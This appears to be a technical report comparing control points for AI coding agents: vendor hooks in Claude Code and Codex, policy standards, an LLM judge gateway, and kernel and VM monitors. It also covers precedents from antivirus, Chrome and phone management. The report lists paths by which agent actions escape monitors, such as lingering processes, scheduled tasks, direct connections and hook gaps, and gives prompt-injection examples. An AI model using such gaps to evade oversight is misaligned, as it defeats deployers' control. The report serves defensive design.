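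The evidence that a hook ran also depends on the version. With log export on, Claude Code can record the time of a permission decision, the verdict and whether a hook made it. But Anthropic says builds from before mid-November 2026 make no such record when a managed hook refuses a direct tool call. The minimum version in Anthropic's sample is one of these builds. An insurer running it could have a working gate but be unable to show an auditor some of the refusals.

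### The same answer in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar hooks. Before a tool call runs, the customer's script receives the tool's name and inputs, and it can allow the call, deny it or rewrite its inputs. As in Claude Code, the vendor's program enforces the script's decision. OpenAI also supplies some of Claude Code's variable names so that existing plugin hooks work in Codex.

The two programs treat the answer "ask" differently, though. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* lists it among the answers that Codex can read but doesn't support for this event. Codex marks the hook as failed, reports an error and continues the tool call. If the insurer moved its release gate to Codex unchanged, the person meant to confirm a staging release would never get the script's question. The release would go ahead unless Codex's separate approval settings stopped it.

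Coverage is narrower too. The hook before a tool call covers file edits, MCP tools and simple shell commands, but misses some other shell commands, web search and various smaller tools. OpenAI calls it "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. By Errico's standard, a hook with such gaps is easy to bypass, however good the customer's script is.

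OpenAI has been closing gaps in hook coverage quickly. *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's file-editing tool triggered no hooks. A user reported the gap on 3 April 2026, a fix followed within two days, and version 0.124 then added coverage of MCP calls. OpenAI declared hooks ready for general use on 14 May. By 25 May, according to *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026), it had issued three more stable releases, and the number of hook events had grown from five in the April documentation to ten. These changes improved the hooks, but they also mean that a deployer's test of hook coverage could be out of date within weeks.

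A new or edited hook in Codex doesn't run until someone has reviewed and trusted that exact version. The rule protects engineers from hostile scripts in projects they download, but even a small edit can disable a safety check until someone approves it again. Hooks from an administrator are exempt, and users can't disable them from the hook menu. As of May 2026, OpenAI lists a time limit among a hook's options, but no equivalent of Claude Code's option to block the call when a script fails.

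Administrators can impose rules on Codex through OpenAI's cloud service, device management on Macs or a system file. Codex combines these sources field by field, so a file on the machine can fill in whatever the cloud settings leave out. This is safer than Claude Code's default of choosing one source, but Codex is more permissive than Claude Code when the cloud rules fail to load. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June 2026, says that Codex applies these rules on a "best-effort" basis and continues without them if it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch a new one. The document describes no setting that would prevent Codex from starting without the cloud rules, so a company that needs certainty that its rules will apply would have to put them on the machine itself.

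OpenAI does not rely on hooks alone for its own use of Codex. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires a sandbox, limits network access to expected destinations and asks for approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one.

### One policy for several runtimes

A company with several kinds of agent would have to rewrite the email rule for each runtime. Microsoft wants to avoid this with the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open standard with accompanying software in its Agent Governance Toolkit. With ACS, the company specifies in one file which policies apply at eight points in an agent's work: when the agent starts and stops, when it receives input and gives its final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call.

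In Microsoft's example, which resembles the email case, an email agent must not write to people outside the company. Before the agent sends a message, the host program (the runtime) passes the tool's name and inputs to the ACS library. The library puts them into a standard form, adds the results of any other checks, such as a scan for sensitive data, and runs the company's rule. If the recipient is outside the company, the rule returns "deny" and the host is supposed to drop the message. The same policy file gives the same verdict in Python and Node hosts. A policy can also return "allow", "warn" or "escalate", and it can remove sensitive text.

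Each ACS evaluation starts with no record of earlier events. If the email rule depends on whether the agent has already read the customer table, the host must include that fact in what it passes to ACS. The host also has to apply the verdict, so ACS would make the company's decision portable but leave enforcement with whoever runs the host.

The same division limits Microsoft's promise that ACS fails closed. The promise covers errors in the policy, the supporting checks or the verdict, but not a host that never calls ACS, because then no evaluation takes place. The standard is also young, and Microsoft's example uses version 0.3.1-beta.

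### A judge between the model and the agent

Google Cloud's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, instead put the check outside the agent, in a proxy called Agent Gateway that handles the traffic between the agent and its model. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, when the model proposes a tool call, the gateway intercepts the response and sends the proposal, the conversation and the company's rules to a policy engine. If the engine rejects the call, the agent receives a denial message in its place, so the runtime never receives the call.

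The engine uses a language model to judge whether the call fits what the user asked for and obeys the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reports Google's example of a finance agent with one rule, which allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses. The engine lets the agent email them to the company's controller but not to an outside investor. In another case, a document contains hidden instructions to delete some draft forecasts. The engine blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it, even though the rule is about email.

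This flexibility makes the judge's verdicts less predictable. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that they may vary and recommends keeping other controls. The insurer's script, by comparison, always rejects a production release without an approved ticket. Google gives the example of a rule that blocks automatic refunds above $75, but a few lines of ordinary code would enforce that limit more reliably. A judge is more useful for deciding whether an action matches a request.

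The customer writes the rules, but Google manages the engine that applies them and supplies the gateway that enforces them. The customer therefore owns less of the decision than it would with its own script behind a hook. The model can come from another company, since the engine reads Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral formats as well as Google's. But the agent must run on Google's platform, with the gateway and a verified identity in place from the start. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a company that left these out must redeploy the agent.

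Google's sample configuration disables failing open. Some calls may still get no verdict, for example if the engine is inactive, the company's settings don't cover the agent's type of request, or the model streams its response. The engine also has a test mode that records verdicts but blocks nothing, which is a sensible way to try out new rules. A "deny" in the log therefore doesn't by itself prove that the call was blocked.

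### Scores against the yardstick

The table's scores are based on the vendors' documentation, since none of these sources reports an independent test. A plain log scores "partial" for receipts because Errico's receipts are signed and include the outcome. The limits the vendors describe mostly concern employees, agents and faulty scripts rather than the vendor's conduct, so even good scores give little assurance to an overseer who distrusts the vendor.

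| Requirement | Claude Code | Codex (mid-2026) | Agent Control Specification | Google's semantic policies (preview) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs before any effect | Yes, for nearly all tool calls, unless the customer runs the hook in the background | Partly: misses some shell commands, web search and other tools | Yes, if the host calls it and waits | Yes, for agents behind the gateway that don't stream responses |
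| Honours the decision | Largely: allow, deny, ask and rewrite | Partly: allow, deny and rewrite, but "ask" lets the call continue | Depends on the host: allow, warn, deny, escalate and redact | Partly: allow and deny only |
| Supplies enough context | Largely: tool, inputs and session, but no user identity in the sample event and a delayed transcript | Largely: tool, inputs and session, but no field for user identity | Depends on what the host passes | Largely: request, conversation, available tools and proposed call |
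| Exports receipts | Partly: logs of decisions, with a gap in builds from before mid-November 2026 | Partly: log export, and hooks can feed the customer's own log | Partly: a final check for logging, with audit functions in the wider toolkit | Partly: logs with verdicts and reasons |
| Can fail closed | Yes, as an option for both the script and the console settings | No option documented for a failed script or a failed fetch of cloud rules | Yes for errors inside ACS, but not if the host never calls it | Yes in the sample configuration, though some requests may get no verdict |

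## Which agent actions can a control see from each position?

Claude Code's hook runs before nearly every tool call, but one tool call can start a program that does many other things. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an experimental tool that uses this hook to check an agent's calls against a company's rules. If the agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives both commands but no record of the files the program opens or the connections it makes. A control elsewhere in the system could detect those but might not be able to determine their purpose.

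### Four places to put a check

One of the four positions Errico compares is a gateway, a proxy between the runtime and its tools. In the email example, a gateway receives the send request with the recipient and the text, so it can apply a rule about outside recipients. It misses any web request, database connection, file access or shell command that doesn't pass through it. It also lacks the employee's original request unless the runtime passes it along.

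Code that the deployer builds into the runtime has the most information, because it can read the request, the conversation and the agent's memory. But it checks only the calls that pass through it. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to connect it to this code, the agent can use that tool without any check.

A kernel-level control observes the files, processes and network connections of every program the agent starts. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that the application's own records may omit scripts and child processes that this control sees. But the control sees the email only as a connection to a mail server followed by encrypted data, so it can't distinguish a message to a colleague from one to a partner firm.

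The fourth position is the vendor's hook. For an agent that the vendor hosts, it is the only one of the four available.

| | Gateway | Deployer's code in the runtime | Kernel | Vendor's hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the deployer must control | The network | The code | The host machine | Only the policy |
| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on the vendor |
| Understanding of each action | High | Very high | Low | Depends on the vendor |
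| Session context | Limited | Full | None | Depends on the vendor |
| Works for vendor-hosted agents | No | No | No | Yes |

These ratings are Errico's judgements, not test results. The gateway's "high" rating for bypass resistance assumes that the network forces all tool traffic through the gateway.

A kernel-level control can't meet Errico's specification on its own. It can enforce flat bans, such as blocking connections to a known malicious address, but not rules that depend on what an action means in context, such as the two-state email rule. If the customer records were in a local file, the control could detect that the agent had opened it and then block outside connections. But it would have to exempt the model company's servers to keep the agent working, as well as the mail server, which carries messages to both colleagues and partners. If the records were in a remote database, the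 control couldn't determine from encrypted traffic which table the agent had read.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to count what each position covers. They listed 15 paths an agent's action can take to its effect and eight designs for placing a control. For each pairing of path and design, they worked out whether the action would cross an enforcement point, cross none, or run into a separate block such as a network filter. Some results depend on how the deployer connects the parts.

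One design has no control. Three use a gateway: a plain one for tool servers reached over HTTP, the same gateway with all other outbound traffic blocked, and a version that also carries traffic to local tool servers. Three more work inside the runtime, using its own permission checks, those checks plus a gateway, or a policy engine in the same process. The last design puts the control in the kernel.

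The table gives the predictions for four of the designs. The other two runtime designs have the same results as the permission checks.

| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Runtime permission checks | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the runtime's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the runtime's own process | No | No | No | Yes |
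| Program started by a tool call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request through a local go-between | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server over input and output pipes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
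| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Task handed to a scheduler or system service | No | No | No | Depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Effect produced from the model's text without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Tool-server request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the runtime | No | No | No | Yes |

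A plain gateway checks one path that agent actions can take, the fuller gateway checks three, the runtime's permission checks cover five, and the kernel position covers 13. Both gateways and the runtime's checks miss five paths: operations by the runtime's own process, local go-betweens, scheduled tasks, lingering processes and requests from tool servers. Adding a gateway to the runtime's checks gives a company more information about some actions but still covers none of these five. The kernel position can't observe tools that work only in memory, but the runtime's checks can.

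The share of paths a control covers can differ from the share of actions it sees. If a company's agent works only through remote tool servers, all its important actions might take the one path that a plain gateway checks. One of the five escapes is also debatable. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file tools as an example of operations that the runtime's own process performs, but Anthropic documents a hook that runs before those tools, so a runtime check can cover some actions on that path, at least in Claude Code.

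Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products into the eight designs, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and kernel-level controls were rare. This is understandable, because a gateway is easier to deploy and its records are easier to read. A kernel-level control has to run on the agent's machine and also picks up activity from unrelated programs.

### What the runs measured

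Toyoda and colleagues then built all eight designs and replayed the same 15 actions on each, without using a model. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's log, so a control couldn't get credit for an action just by logging it. Before each run, they confirmed that the control could refuse a forbidden action.

The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: operations by the runtime's own process, direct network connections, tool servers reached over HTTP, and tool servers reached over pipes. Results for the other 11 paths rest on analysis alone.

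Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight were file writes, process launches, direct network connections and access to credentials.

| Design | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | Checked those over HTTP | Checked none |
| Gateway with other traffic blocked | Checked those over HTTP | Checked none, but the network filter stopped two |
| Runtime designs | Checked all seven | Checked none |
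| Kernel (ActPlane) | Checked none | Checked seven |

ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, the kernel position covers all four of the tested paths. They say that the runs confirmed this analysis under every design, but that overstates the result for the kernel, because a control that made full use of the position would have checked all 15 actions.

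The shortfall arose because a control in the kernel observes only the events its developers chose to attach it to, out of all those its position lets it see. ActPlane's hooks didn't cover the tool-call channels, and a documented gap let one network send through. The separate sensor, also in the kernel, did record these actions, so they were visible from that position. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

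The process launches need a different explanation. They bypassed the runtime's checks in every run, even though those checks cover programs started by a tool call, according to the analysis. The likely reason is that no tool call started them. Toyoda and colleagues say their actions did not include the subprocess path, so the launches appear to have come directly from the runtime's own process, though the researchers don't say so explicitly. If this explanation is right, the runs did not test the "yes" for programs started by a tool call.

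Together, the runtime and ActPlane would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, all except the one network send. That supports combining the two positions, although "checked" means only that an action reached an enforcement point, where a badly written policy could still have allowed it.

### Recovering the meaning

A kernel-level control is more useful if it has information about what the agent is trying to do. In ActPlane, an agent reads a project's written instructions and translates them into kernel rules. For example, "run tests before committing" becomes a rule that names the project's test command. The agent can add restrictions for itself but can't weaken those loaded before it started.

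In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their system of the same name on 190 short pieces of simulated coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. Some broke it directly with a tool call, others through a script or a harmless-looking file that contained the forbidden step. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for three controls that examined tool calls. All the systems did about equally well on the direct violations, but the tool-call controls caught almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane slowed agent work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel, the heaviest test, by up to 8.4%.

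In the cases ActPlane detected, agents went on to obey the rule 31.4% of the time after a generic refusal and 97.7% of the time after an explanation of which rule applied and what to do instead. Translation produced some overly broad rules, which caused 17 of the 18 cases in which ActPlane wrongly stopped permitted work.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to judge an agent's requests to the operating system before they take effect. In the paper's main example, a tool checks a code patch as advertised but also deletes a system file. Neither the tool call nor its output reveals the deletion. AgentBouncer intercepts the request to delete the file and uses the model to judge whether the deletion is safe and necessary for the task.

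In a test with 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced their success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task. Fixed rules and stored decisions handle most requests, and the model evaluates the rest.

But AgentBouncer gets the context for these judgements from the runtime, which has to report each tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. A deployer that moves its control towards the kernel to avoid relying on the runtime may therefore still rely on it for the context needed to interpret requests. This is less serious than relying on it for enforcement, because AgentBouncer can intercept a request even if the runtime describes it badly. Joos and Pradel also assume that the runtime comes from a trusted vendor.

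### Holding an action until its purpose is clear

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) gets some of the missing context by waiting. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Changes to the working folder and all network requests must pass through a monitor outside the virtual machine. The monitor doesn't use the runtime's hooks, so it works with an unmodified closed-source agent. Its proxy also decrypts web traffic, so it can read contents that a kernel-level control usually can't.

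The deployer's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor releases actions that clearly satisfy the policy, refuses those a rule forbids, and holds the rest. A separate language model or a person later decides whether to release the held actions, but can't overturn a refusal.

Suppose an agent follows an online setup guide and tries to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing the change would often prevent useful work. KAIROS instead puts the script in a temporary copy of the folder and lets the agent continue. At the next commit, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address. The policy blocks the request, and the judge, which now has evidence of what the script does, discards the script.

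Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata can withhold an action and release it later. KAIROS can apply this idea to some network requests by holding them and giving the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a page, the decision has to come before the request leaves.

| Test | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with KAIROS | Effect on ordinary work |
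|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 85.1% of tasks completed when not under attack, against 82.7% without a defence |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | 37.8% | 1.7% | 37.1% of tasks completed under attack, against 55.5% without a defence |
| AutoDojo, whose attacker rewrites failed attacks | 52.4% | 8.8% | 65.3% of tasks completed when not under attack, against 66.7% without a defence |

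On AgentDojo, the agent completed far more ordinary tasks when KAIROS held actions than when it refused them outright. With refusals, the agent completed only 42.7% of these tasks, with no measurable gain in security. Holding actions disrupted open-ended tasks more, because later steps often depended on the held actions. The judge increased token use by 17.7% in normal work and 33.6% under attack, while the monitor added about two milliseconds to each file operation and just over one to each network request.

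These benchmarks simulate their tools, so there was no virtual machine boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for KAIROS that included the tool's name and arguments. A deployed monitor would have to work from file operations and network requests, which are harder to interpret. The scores are therefore better evidence for holding and judging actions than for interpreting them from what is visible at the boundary.

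KAIROS also leaves one channel open, the traffic to the model company, which it decrypts and logs but never blocks. This design assumes that the company isn't working with the attacker. If the runtime vendor also supplies the model, an overseer who distrusts that vendor can't accept this assumption. A deployer could remove the channel by running the model inside the virtual machine.

### Gaps in timing and settings

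A check in the right position can still fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, one action could run while another from the same step was waiting for approval. If the action that ran sent an email, rejecting the plan afterward would be too late to stop it.

Khan found this in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. It was uncommon in everyday use, because the models made their changes one at a time on realistic customer-service tasks, but hostile text could reliably trigger it. Khan fixed this with a gate outside the framework that holds every action until the person decides. The gate added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if every action has to pass through it.

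Settings can also leave an installed control doing nothing. The gateway designs in the guardscope tests used part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, even though its dashboard may show the agent as "governed". Like the Agent Control Specification, it also evaluates each call without considering earlier ones. A gateway could keep a record of earlier calls, and Microsoft said in April 2026 that it planned to add rules about sequences of calls.

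Claims of full coverage deserve caution for the same reasons. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes tool controls for an experimental operating system, originally claimed that the controls checked all 123 paths. Its author later withdrew the claim and disclosed six unchecked paths. The narrower claim is more useful to a buyer because it identifies the gaps.

### When several checks share one hook

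Companies often respond to gaps by adding more checks, but another check helps less if it tends to miss the same actions as the existing ones. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 forbidden actions and each of two checks misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the first check misses 100 actions and the second catches 90 of those, so both miss only 10, or 1% of the total.

Now suppose both checks rely on a vendor's hook that never fires for 5% of the actions. Neither check receives those 50 actions, and together they miss 1% of the other 950, or 9.5 on average. That makes 59.5 missed actions in total, or about 6%. A third check on the same hook lowers the total only to about 51, or 5.1%.

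In general, if the hook fails to fire for a share h of forbidden actions, and each of n independent checks misses a share p of the actions it receives, the share missed is

m = h + (1 − h)pⁿ

More checks in the same position shrink the second term, but m can never fall below h. If a third check in a different position also misses 10% of actions, independently of the hook and the other checks, it lets through only about six of the 59.5 remaining actions, or 0.6% of the total.

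These numbers are illustrative, and nobody in this literature has measured h for a vendor's hook in ordinary use. The guardscope runs can't supply it, because the researchers chose their 15 actions to cover different paths, not to match how often agents use them. The share would also change under attack, since an attacker who can steer the agent could favour actions the hook misses.

It is also optimistic to assume that the checks fail independently, especially when they are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Two AI judges could therefore jointly miss more than 1% even if the hook always fired.

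A deployer that runs the vendor's program on its own machine can add a separate check in the kernel or around a virtual machine, without the vendor's hook or cooperation. If the vendor hosts the agent, the deployer can't reach those positions, but Errico suggests putting checks in the tools and services that the deployer runs itself. In the email case, the company might own both the customer database and the mail server. The database could record that the agent had read the customer table, and the mail server could check that record before accepting a message addressed outside the company. This would enforce the two-state rule without the vendor's hook, as long as the agent had no other way to read the records or send email, and both systems could tell which session a request came from.

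## What happened when other platforms controlled the hooks that independent tools used?

A company that checks its agents from the operating system's kernel depends on the operating system's owner to keep allowing outside code in, instead of depending on the runtime vendor's hook. Antivirus makers have long depended on Microsoft in this way. Content blockers depend on browser makers, and employers that manage staff phones depend on Apple and Google. In all three cases, the platform's owner changed the terms of access after outsiders had built products that relied on that access.

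### Antivirus makers and the Windows kernel

Antivirus software needs to know when a program is about to open or run a file, and sometimes has to stop it. Some vendors used to do this by altering a table in the Windows kernel that directs programs' requests to the right routines, so that each request reached the vendor's code first. Microsoft had not offered this table as a hook, and viruses could alter it too.

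Microsoft added PatchGuard to 64-bit Windows to stop rogue programs from changing the kernel, according to Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). A column in eWeek says that Microsoft left it out of 32-bit Windows mainly to accommodate vendors such as McAfee, which relied on changing the kernel.

The dispute became public in 2006, shortly before the release of Windows Vista. Symantec lobbied the European Union, and McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006). The vendors complained that tools that watch programs for suspicious behaviour would work less well. They also complained of unfair competition, and Symantec implied that Microsoft's own products could get around PatchGuard. CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors* quotes a Gartner analyst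 who noted that Microsoft had only very recently started to sell security products. Microsoft's Ben Fathi told eWeek that the vendors wanted a less secure system "to keep the patients sick" so they could keep selling the medicine.

Both sides had a point. A kernel that anyone can modify is dangerous, and a company that closes its kernel while entering the security market gains an advantage over its rivals.

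The European Commission took up the vendors' concerns, and Microsoft partly gave way. In the *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006), Microsoft's general counsel says PatchGuard will stay but the company will create new kernel-level interfaces for security vendors. Microsoft also changed Windows Security Center, which warns users about problems such as a disabled firewall. A rival's program could now signal to Windows that it would send these warnings itself, and Windows would resume its own if the user removed that program.

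Vendors that lost their old methods when Vista launched had to wait for Microsoft to finish the kernel interfaces that would replace them. Microsoft planned to release Vista to large business customers in November 2006 but published only a first draft of the interfaces in December, according to *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* (Cherry, 2007).

### A promise of equal access

Microsoft made a stronger commitment three years later, as part of a wider competition case. In October, Microsoft (2009) said it would respond to security vendors' feedback by disclosing certain interfaces that its own security products used. In its formal undertaking that December, Microsoft (2009) promised to document every Windows interface those products call and to make it available to rival security products. If publishing an interface openly would create a security risk, vendors would get access under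 a free licence on fair terms.

Under the undertaking, Microsoft had to provide the documentation once it had given outsiders a sufficiently stable test version of the software, so that rivals could adapt before the final release. Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years, in December 2019 at the earliest, if it gave a year's notice.

Microsoft promised equal access but did not guarantee any particular depth of access, a distinction that became important in 2024. If Microsoft's own products stopped using a kernel interface, this clause would not oblige Microsoft to keep that interface open to others.

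### The outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, has a driver in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the driver gives Falcon a wide view of the system, lets it block malicious programs and files, and lets it start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon's detection rules far more often than its code. In February 2024, it added a new kind of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of these rules had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to read it.

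On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that tested the 21st field. Its validation software approved the rule on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and so read memory it should not have accessed. Such an error would normally crash only the program that made it, but Falcon was running in the kernel, so the error crashed Windows.

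The fault hit 8.5 million computers. Armangau (2024) reported in *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* that airlines grounded flights, shops could not take card payments, and hospitals cancelled operations. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

The CrowdStrike outage is as serious a warning about independent enforcement as the Vista dispute is about platform owners. CrowdStrike was an outsider with nearly everything an overseer could want, including software that ran below other programs, the power to block, and the ability to change its rules within hours. Those powers let one bad rule stop millions of machines. Microsoft's certification programme tested each new version of CrowdStrike's Falcon software with the rules then in use, so it could not catch a faulty rule that CrowdStrike wrote later. Customers had too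 little control over rule updates to hold this one back.

CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Neither change makes Falcon more dependent on Microsoft, though a staged release leaves some machines without a new rule for longer.

Microsoft blamed the 2009 undertaking for the global IT outage. Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying the company "cannot legally wall off its operating system in the same way Apple does". The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security within competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised such a concern. Crofts and Hirst (2024) report that the EU's top competition enforcer repeated the denial in September 2024.

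The text of the undertaking favours the Commission. Microsoft had to let rivals use the same interfaces as its own security products, but it could have moved those products out of the kernel and offered rivals the same new interface. Stieffatre, in *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout*, reported that the Commission also argued that competition makes computer systems more resilient, because a failure at one supplier does not affect everyone. The outage partly supports this. Windows computers without CrowdStrike's product kept working, whereas the same mistake by a sole supplier could have stopped them all. But competition did not protect the airlines and hospitals that had all chosen CrowdStrike.

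### Moving security products out of the kernel

After the outage, Microsoft first tightened its rules for security vendors, then began building them an interface outside the kernel. Since April 2025, antivirus makers have had to meet new requirements to keep getting their Windows drivers signed, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members of its antivirus partner programme must test how they respond to incidents, release updates gradually and monitor the effects. These precautions are sensible after July 2024, but they also give Microsoft more power over companies it competes with, since it sets the programme's entry conditions and does not accept every applicant.

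The new interface, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, a security product runs as an ordinary program and registers for events such as file changes, new processes and edits to the Windows registry, a database of settings. Windows notifies the product when one occurs, and the product can block the event. If the product crashes, the rest of the machine should keep running.

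The outside vendor still owns the decision point, but the enforcement point moves from its own driver into Microsoft's code. An antivirus maker that relies wholly on the new platform would be in much the same position as a company that relies on a runtime vendor's hook.

Vendors do not have to accept that position yet. Microsoft still supports third-party kernel drivers, and CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection. Microsoft also plans to use the platform for its own antivirus product, Defender, with a preview due in early 2027, so it has a reason to make the interface good. However, Defender's developers can presumably ask their Windows colleagues for changes more easily than a rival can.

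Seven outside vendors have announced products for the platform, with release dates between late 2026 and mid-2027. Many more companies have a stake in it. In *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2*, the security researcher msuiche counted kernel drivers from 637 endpoint security vendors. Most of the announced products have not been released yet, so it is too early to say whether security software outside the kernel will catch as many attacks as software inside it.

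### Content blockers in Chrome

Extension developers had no driver to fall back on when Google changed Chrome's extension rules. Under the old rules, called Manifest V2, content blockers such as uBlock Origin used the webRequest interface. Before Chrome fetched an advert or a tracking script, it passed the request to the extension and waited for its response. The extension could allow, cancel or redirect the request, much as a customer's script does behind Claude Code's hook.

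Google published its plan for Manifest V3 in late 2018. Under Manifest V3, most Chrome extensions can still observe requests, but they can't pause them. Instead, they give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies it.

Google argued that the change would protect privacy and speed up browsing, because extensions would no longer need to read every request and Chrome would not have to wait for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that malicious extensions could still watch users' traffic, while privacy tools would become less effective. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it had a commercial interest in how well the blockers worked. It first planned to allow each extension 30,000 rules, fewer than some popular blocking lists contained, and raised the limit after developers objected.

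Google began switching off the old extensions for ordinary users in 2024. A policy that let companies keep them ended in 2025, but extensions that an administrator installs through company policy can still use webRequest to block requests under Manifest V3. A company's security team can therefore keep a decision point that individual users have lost. Individuals can switch to Firefox, where Mozilla has kept the blocking interface.

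The measured effect on ad blocking has been smaller than critics feared. In *Privacy vs. Profit*, Lukic and Papadopoulos (2025) compared the old and new versions of four popular blockers on websites with ads. They found no statistically significant drop in ad or tracker blocking, and some of the new versions blocked slightly more trackers.

That result is good evidence about ordinary adverts, which a blocker can often recognise from the address alone, but weaker evidence about rules that depend on earlier events. Suppose a company wants to block uploads to outside sites after an employee has opened a confidential page. An extension without the company exception could detect the page and then add a rule to Chrome's list, but an upload that started before Chrome applied the new rule would get through. An agent vendor that replaced its hook with a fixed list of rules would create the same problem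 for the two-state email rule.

### Phones that employers manage

Mobile device management is the most encouraging of the three precedents, and Errico points to it as a model for agents. An employer sets rules on a management server, such as requiring a passcode on staff phones or preventing users from installing certain apps. The server sends the rules to the phone, and Apple's or Google's operating system enforces them. On a company-owned phone, the employer can usually stop the user from removing the rules.

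The employer owns the policy here but not the enforcement point. It can choose only from the restrictions the platform offers, and it relies mainly on the phone's own software to learn whether the phone complies. Many employers accept this because they share Apple's and Google's worries about thieves, malware and careless staff, and few use device management to check on Apple.

Some parental-control apps used Apple's device management system to let parents limit their children's phone use. In 2018, Apple introduced its own Screen Time feature, and over the following year it removed or restricted many of the rival apps. Apple said that device management gave app makers too much access to a child's phone. That was a reasonable privacy concern, but Apple had allowed the practice before it had a competing product. After public criticism, Apple changed its rules in June 2019 to let these apps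 use device management in limited ways, and in 2021 it opened parts of Screen Time to outside developers.

Google has also moved enforcement towards its own software. It phased out an older Android interface that outside management apps used to set restrictions. In its newer management service, Google's own app applies the employer's rules on the phone. The replacement gives employers better control over work phones, so a platform's unilateral change can benefit customers. Outside tool makers still have to rebuild their products on the platform's schedule.

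### How far agents resemble these platforms

The conflict of interest may be sharper for agents, because a company such as Microsoft can supply the agent, the operating system and the security product. Microsoft has been adding agent controls to Windows, including a preview of a gateway between applications and tool servers. It has also added them to Defender. Microsoft says a 2026 preview of Defender inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses on Windows machines and can block risky actions before they run. These products could protect customers well against a misled agent, but an independent company that makes a similar tool has to compete with Microsoft while relying on it for access.

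Chrome is the closest parallel for an overseer that distrusts the vendor. Content blockers interfere with Google's main source of income, and an auditor or regulator may likewise want to restrict or record something that an agent vendor would rather leave alone. Antivirus makers and Microsoft, by contrast, both want to stop malware, even when they disagree about how.

The outage suggests a different risk for agents. If thousands of companies used the same outside policy service and all their agents failed closed, a faulty rule that denied every tool call would stop all those agents at once. Their computers would keep running, so recovery should be easier than in July 2024, when the machines crashed. A company could reduce the risk by testing new rules on a few agents first and keeping the last working version.

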